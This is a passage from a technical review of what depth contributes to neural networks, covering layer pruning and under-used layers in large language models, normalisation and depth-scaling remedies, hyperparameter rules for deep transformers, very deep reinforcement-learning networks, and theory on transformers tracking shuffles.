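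These proofs support the weak form less directly, because their targets were deliberately chosen so that the networks can't all represent them equally well. Linear networks are still a cleaner test of the weak form.

How well the proofs explain practice depends on whether real tasks have this hierarchical structure and whether ordinary training uses it. The CIFAR-10 results fit a hierarchy, but any task with diminishing returns from depth could produce them. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) separates whether a network that follows a target's structure exists from how likely training is to find it. It reports that training finds such networks only within a narrow range of widths and depths, so a deep network may fail to learn a hierarchical task step by step even when it has enough layers to do so.

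## 2024 to 2026: what depth does in language models and reinforcement learning

Large language models are a natural place to check whether ordinary training uses many layers to build results step by step. They are deep (the largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers), and people give them problems that take many steps to solve. Most of them are transformers. A transformer layer first lets each token (a word or part of a word) collect information from other tokens, which is called attention, and then passes each token separately through a small network with one hidden layer, the MLP. It adds both outputs to a running list of numbers for that token, the residual stream:

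$$x' = x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),\qquad y = x'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales its input to a standard size. Researchers count the whole block as one layer, although it contains several successive layers of weights.

Language models are usually trained on each text only once, so their training loss is also an estimate of their loss on new text. A difference in loss between two models therefore comes from their expressive power or their training, and overfitting contributes little. A suitable inductive bias can also make the loss fall faster.

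### Layers a model can do without

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the run of consecutive layers that changed the residual stream least, then repaired the damage with a little extra training. They could remove up to half the layers of some models with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Mathematical reasoning suffered much more. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing layers also harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from reasoning longer before it answers.

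Like a successful shallow student, a pruned model that still does well on the knowledge test shows that the test did not require all of the original model's depth, but not that training a shallower model from scratch would have worked as well.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B as it processed school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction for the current token, but barely changed what later layers computed or what the model predicted for later tokens. The later layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction instead of producing results for other layers to use.

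If a model solves problems in stages, it should rely more on later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues measured this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score stayed flat as maths problems got harder and as questions required longer chains of facts, with 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps from the residual stream of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a separately trained 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

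Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same under-use of depth in Qwen models of several sizes, including versions trained to reason. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 language models, deeper ones scored higher even after controlling for other measures of scale. That correlation can't show whether deeper models score higher because they have more expressive power or because they are easier to train.

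### Why later layers change so little

Part of the explanation is geometric. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) assumes that every layer adds an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream. After $L$ layers, the stream's squared length is $L$ on average, so its length is about $\sqrt L$. The second layer therefore turns the stream by about 45 degrees, and the 81st by only about 6 degrees. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training recipes penalise them.

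Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the position of the normalisation. In the design above, called pre-layer normalisation, each step normalises its input but nothing shrinks the stream itself. If the stream has standard deviation $\sigma$, normalising divides by $\sigma$, so the derivative of a step is

$$I+\text{a term that shrinks roughly like }1/\sigma$$

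where $I$ is the identity matrix. As σ grows, the step comes closer to copying its input. Under simplifying assumptions, Sun and colleagues proved that the variance $\sigma^2$ grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially.

The explanation was tested by training two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where the normalisation came. In the model with pre-layer normalisation, removing any single layer after the first usually did little damage. The early layers were the dispensable ones in the model that normalised after each addition.

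The proposed remedy multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$. The layer can still express the same functions, because the next weight matrix can be $\sqrt\ell$ times larger. Any change in the loss must therefore come from training. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last layer was about 25 with the remedy and 175 without it, and removing later layers did more damage when the remedy was used. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss after 20 billion tokens was 2.50 with the remedy and 2.69 without it.

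Sun and colleagues compared the methods with the same settings, so some of that gain may have come from a learning rate that suited one method better. Later work also casts doubt on how widely the remedy works.

### Unneeded or poorly trained?

A layer that does little might be unnecessary for the task, or training might have failed to find a good use for it. One way to tell is to train the same architecture differently. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, did this by starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of layers into the middle as training went on. They compared two such methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, with ordinary training and with the $1/\sqrt\ell$ remedy. These are the results for 1.7 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens:

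| Training method | Loss on new text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| $1/\sqrt\ell$ scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| Growing (MIDAS) | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Growing (LIDAS) | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Models grown by adding layers during training relied more on their later layers than ordinary models did. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown model's accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. Growing also made training 29% faster, because the early stages used fewer layers.

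Inductive bias is the remaining explanation for the better reasoning. The final architectures are the same, so they have the same expressive power, and the losses are almost equal, so easier optimisation of the training objective can't explain the difference either. Growing the model leads training to a different solution that fits text about equally well but does better on reasoning tasks. So at least some under-used layers had the capacity to do more.

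The $1/\sqrt\ell$ remedy didn't lower the loss in this larger model, and Kapl and colleagues found that it shifted work towards earlier layers, the opposite of its purpose. Their models trained on far more text than those of Sun and colleagues, so the remedy may mainly speed up early progress. Uneven growth in the residual stream is a plausible cause of weak later layers, but correcting it evidently doesn't guarantee that training will use them. (Adding layers does make the growth worse. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found more variance and less useful layers in the deeper models.)

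How a model uses its layers also depends on what it has to predict. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems and found, in the few examples they examined, that these models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in models that had to predict only the answers and not the questions. Training on ordinary text may do little to make a model solve problems in stages across its layers.

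### Layers that average out errors

Layers can be useful without building on one another. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turned the residual stream in the Pythia language models. In one model, all the middle layers turned it by similarly small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. Each turn was smaller in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If extra layers added new levels of abstraction, the early layers should have stayed much the same.

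They then fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 training runs from the Chinchilla study of language models:

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{m^{a}}+\frac{B}{\ell^{b}}+\frac{C}{D^{c}}$$

Here $m$ is the width, $\ell$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training text, and $E$ the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are fitted constants. The exponent for depth, $b$, is 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

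Averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers estimates the same change to the stream, with independent errors. The error of the average then shrinks like $1/\sqrt\ell$. Near the best solution, the loss depends on the square of this error, which shrinks like $1/\ell$. Veit and colleagues had described residual networks for images in similar terms. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), suggests that the layers become so similar because of the non-linear form of attention.

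On this account, depth adds power by making the result more accurate, as a larger ensemble would, rather than by allowing computations that a network with few layers can't perform.

Poor training could also produce an exponent close to 1. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to copy a 128-layer one. The exponent was close to 1 when the larger network's layers were unrelated. When the layers were all identical, the exponent rose to about 3 once the small networks were trained for long enough, but stayed near 1 until then. Liu and colleagues think poor training is unlikely to explain the exponent in language models, but acknowledge that they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

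### Settings that suit deep models

Deep models may also do badly because engineers tune the settings on shallow ones. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested rules for adjusting those settings as a model gets deeper. The rules multiply the output of each residual step by a power of the number of layers $L$:

$$h \leftarrow h+L^{-\alpha}F(h)$$

A toy version with one number per layer shows why α matters. Let $F(h)=w_2w_1h$, and suppose a training step changes both weights by $\delta$. The output of the layer changes by

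$$L^{-\alpha}\,(w_2\delta+w_1\delta+\delta^2)\,h$$

For the layers together to change the result by a sensible amount, each should contribute about $1/L$, which requires $\delta$ to be about $L^{\alpha-1}$. The last term is about $L^{\alpha-1}$ times the size of the others. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 100 layers, it is a tenth the size of the others, and it keeps shrinking as layers are added, so each layer responds almost linearly to changes in its weights. This resembles the extremely wide networks whose features stay fixed. With $\alpha=1$, the relative size of the terms is the same at any depth. Dey and colleagues call the rule with $\alpha=1$ CompleteP, which also adjusts learning rates, starting weights and other settings.

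Dey and colleagues found that with CompleteP, the learning rate that worked best for 2 layers still worked best for 128. The other rules they tried needed retuning at each depth. They then compared a wide and a deep model with about 1.5 billion parameters each, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. The table gives the loss on new text. The rule called μP adjusts for width but not depth.

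| Rule | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Cost of extra depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

Multiplying a layer's output by a constant doesn't change what it can express, so the differences within each column come from training. CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss with 32 layers, and 34.4% less with 179. Unsuitable settings therefore caused about half of the very deep model's disadvantage.

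CompleteP helps deep models, but these results don't show that deeper is better. The 32-layer model still performed best, and the best shape was the same as under μP. CompleteP mostly widened the range of shapes that work nearly as well. The width could fall to 12 times the depth before the loss rose by more than 1%, compared with 39 times under μP.

Commercial developers make similar adjustments. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large language model whose normalisation starts at a scale that shrinks with depth, to keep training stable.

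*LayerRoPE* (2026) extended such comparisons to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned for every method at every depth. Models with normalisation after each addition diverged at 192 layers or more. Those with the $1/\sqrt\ell$ remedy got worse beyond 96 layers, and those with ordinary pre-layer normalisation improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512. DeepNet, an older design for very deep transformers, improved with each increase in depth, as did the paper's own method, which had the lowest loss at every depth. If the width stays the same, a 512-layer model can compute anything a 256-layer one can, so a higher loss at 512 layers means that training failed, as it did in the deep plain networks of He and colleagues.

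### Deep or wide at the same size?

Fair settings matter in a 2026 dispute over whether transformers are too deep. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers and concluded that developers give such models too many layers. In their main example, a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion parameters had a lower loss (2.298) than a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion (2.417).

Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every model, which Dey and colleagues found puts deep models at a disadvantage. They also trained each model only once. At a fixed width of 512, going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss from 3.435 to 3.468, but going on to 32 layers lowered it again to 3.441. Differences that small could be chance. If the rise at 24 layers is real, it is again a failure of training, which Fahim and Karim attribute to gradients that fade before they reach the early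 layers. Their results therefore count against the idea that deeper transformers are easier to train, but are little evidence about their expressive power.

Fahim and Karim's recommendation also differs from Liu and colleagues'. With ten times as much computation, Fahim and Karim would make a model about 2.2 times as wide and only 1.3 times as deep. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the width and depth exponents are both close to 1. Since the number of parameters is proportional to $m^2\ell$, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, so a model with eight times the parameters should be twice as wide and twice as deep. Dey and colleagues' results are closer to Fahim and Karim's advice. They found that the best ratio of width to depth rose with model size, even under CompleteP, but they tested only three sizes.

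All these comparisons use average loss on text. Most of that loss may be unrelated to problems that require many steps, so a model could gain little on average from extra layers and still need them for particular tasks. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) argues conversely that a proof of greater expressive power doesn't determine the best shape for language data or for a given training recipe.

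### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

The largest reported gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually with networks of only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach given positions. One network learned to recognise which states tend to follow which actions, and another used it to choose actions. Both were ordinary fully connected networks with residual connections and normalisation.

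Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times in long mazes and more than 50 times on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. For example, the humanoid threw itself towards the target with 4 layers but walked with 16. In one maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though the network that chose actions had only 512 because training became unstable beyond that.

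Parameter count doesn't explain the gains from depth. On three tasks, networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed networks with 4 layers of 2,048 units, which have about 35 million parameters. Even a 32-layer network of width 256 has only about 2 million.

A deeper network also explores better and so collects better data. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by having one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to expressive power, but the experiment only rules out differences in data. The shallow network may have been able to represent an equally good strategy without finding it, or may have generalised worse. Training it to copy the deep network, as Ba and Caruana did, would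 help to distinguish these explanations.

Another test measured generalisation. The agents practised only on goals up to 3 units away and then had to reach goals up to 6 units away around a wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest.

The gains also depended on the learning algorithm. With three standard methods that learn from estimates of future reward, using more than 4 layers either didn't help or made performance worse. When the successful algorithm learned from a fixed set of recorded data, 4 layers were often best. The deeper networks had greater expressive power in all these cases, so that power can't be enough by itself to produce the gains. This fits Ba and Caruana's suggestion that the value of depth depends on the training procedure, though here shallow networks did at least as well with most procedures.

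### Tasks that need more layers

The clearest evidence that depth adds expressive power comes from problems in which each step depends on the one before. One example is tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles and giving the position of every cup after each shuffle. A network could apply the shuffles one at a time, but it can also combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ shuffles.

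Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can do this kind of computation with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 80 layers for about 262,000. The result covers all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass. They proved a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of $n$ points, but the transformer then needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about 2 million for 128 points.

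Extra width is a poor substitute for extra layers. If the number of layers stays fixed and the width grows only polynomially with $n$, the transformer is no more powerful than a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't solve these problems, but nobody has proved it. Counting is enough for parity, but it doesn't work here because the order of the shuffles matters.

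Merrill and Sabharwal also checked whether training finds these solutions. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles from a set of 60, and recorded the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. With a width of 512, doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theorem. With 6 layers, doubling the width added only about 7 shuffles to the length.

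A transformer with 24 layers of width 512 has about as many parameters as one with 6 layers of width 1,024, ignoring those that convert tokens to and from numbers. The fitted lines imply that the deep one can follow about 310 shuffles and the wide one about 30. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation with so much data. The theorem doesn't prove that 6 layers are too few for 31 shuffles, so poor training could still account for part of the gap. But the required depth grows with length in the way the theory of power predicts, which the training-ease claim gives no reason to expect.

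The task is artificial, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating such results to the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge. Language models can also get more steps by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which lets the same layers work on a problem repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that writing a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ is not enough to replace the extra layers, again assuming the standard conjectures. With many more written steps, a model with few layers can follow a long calculation, but it has to generate a token for each step.
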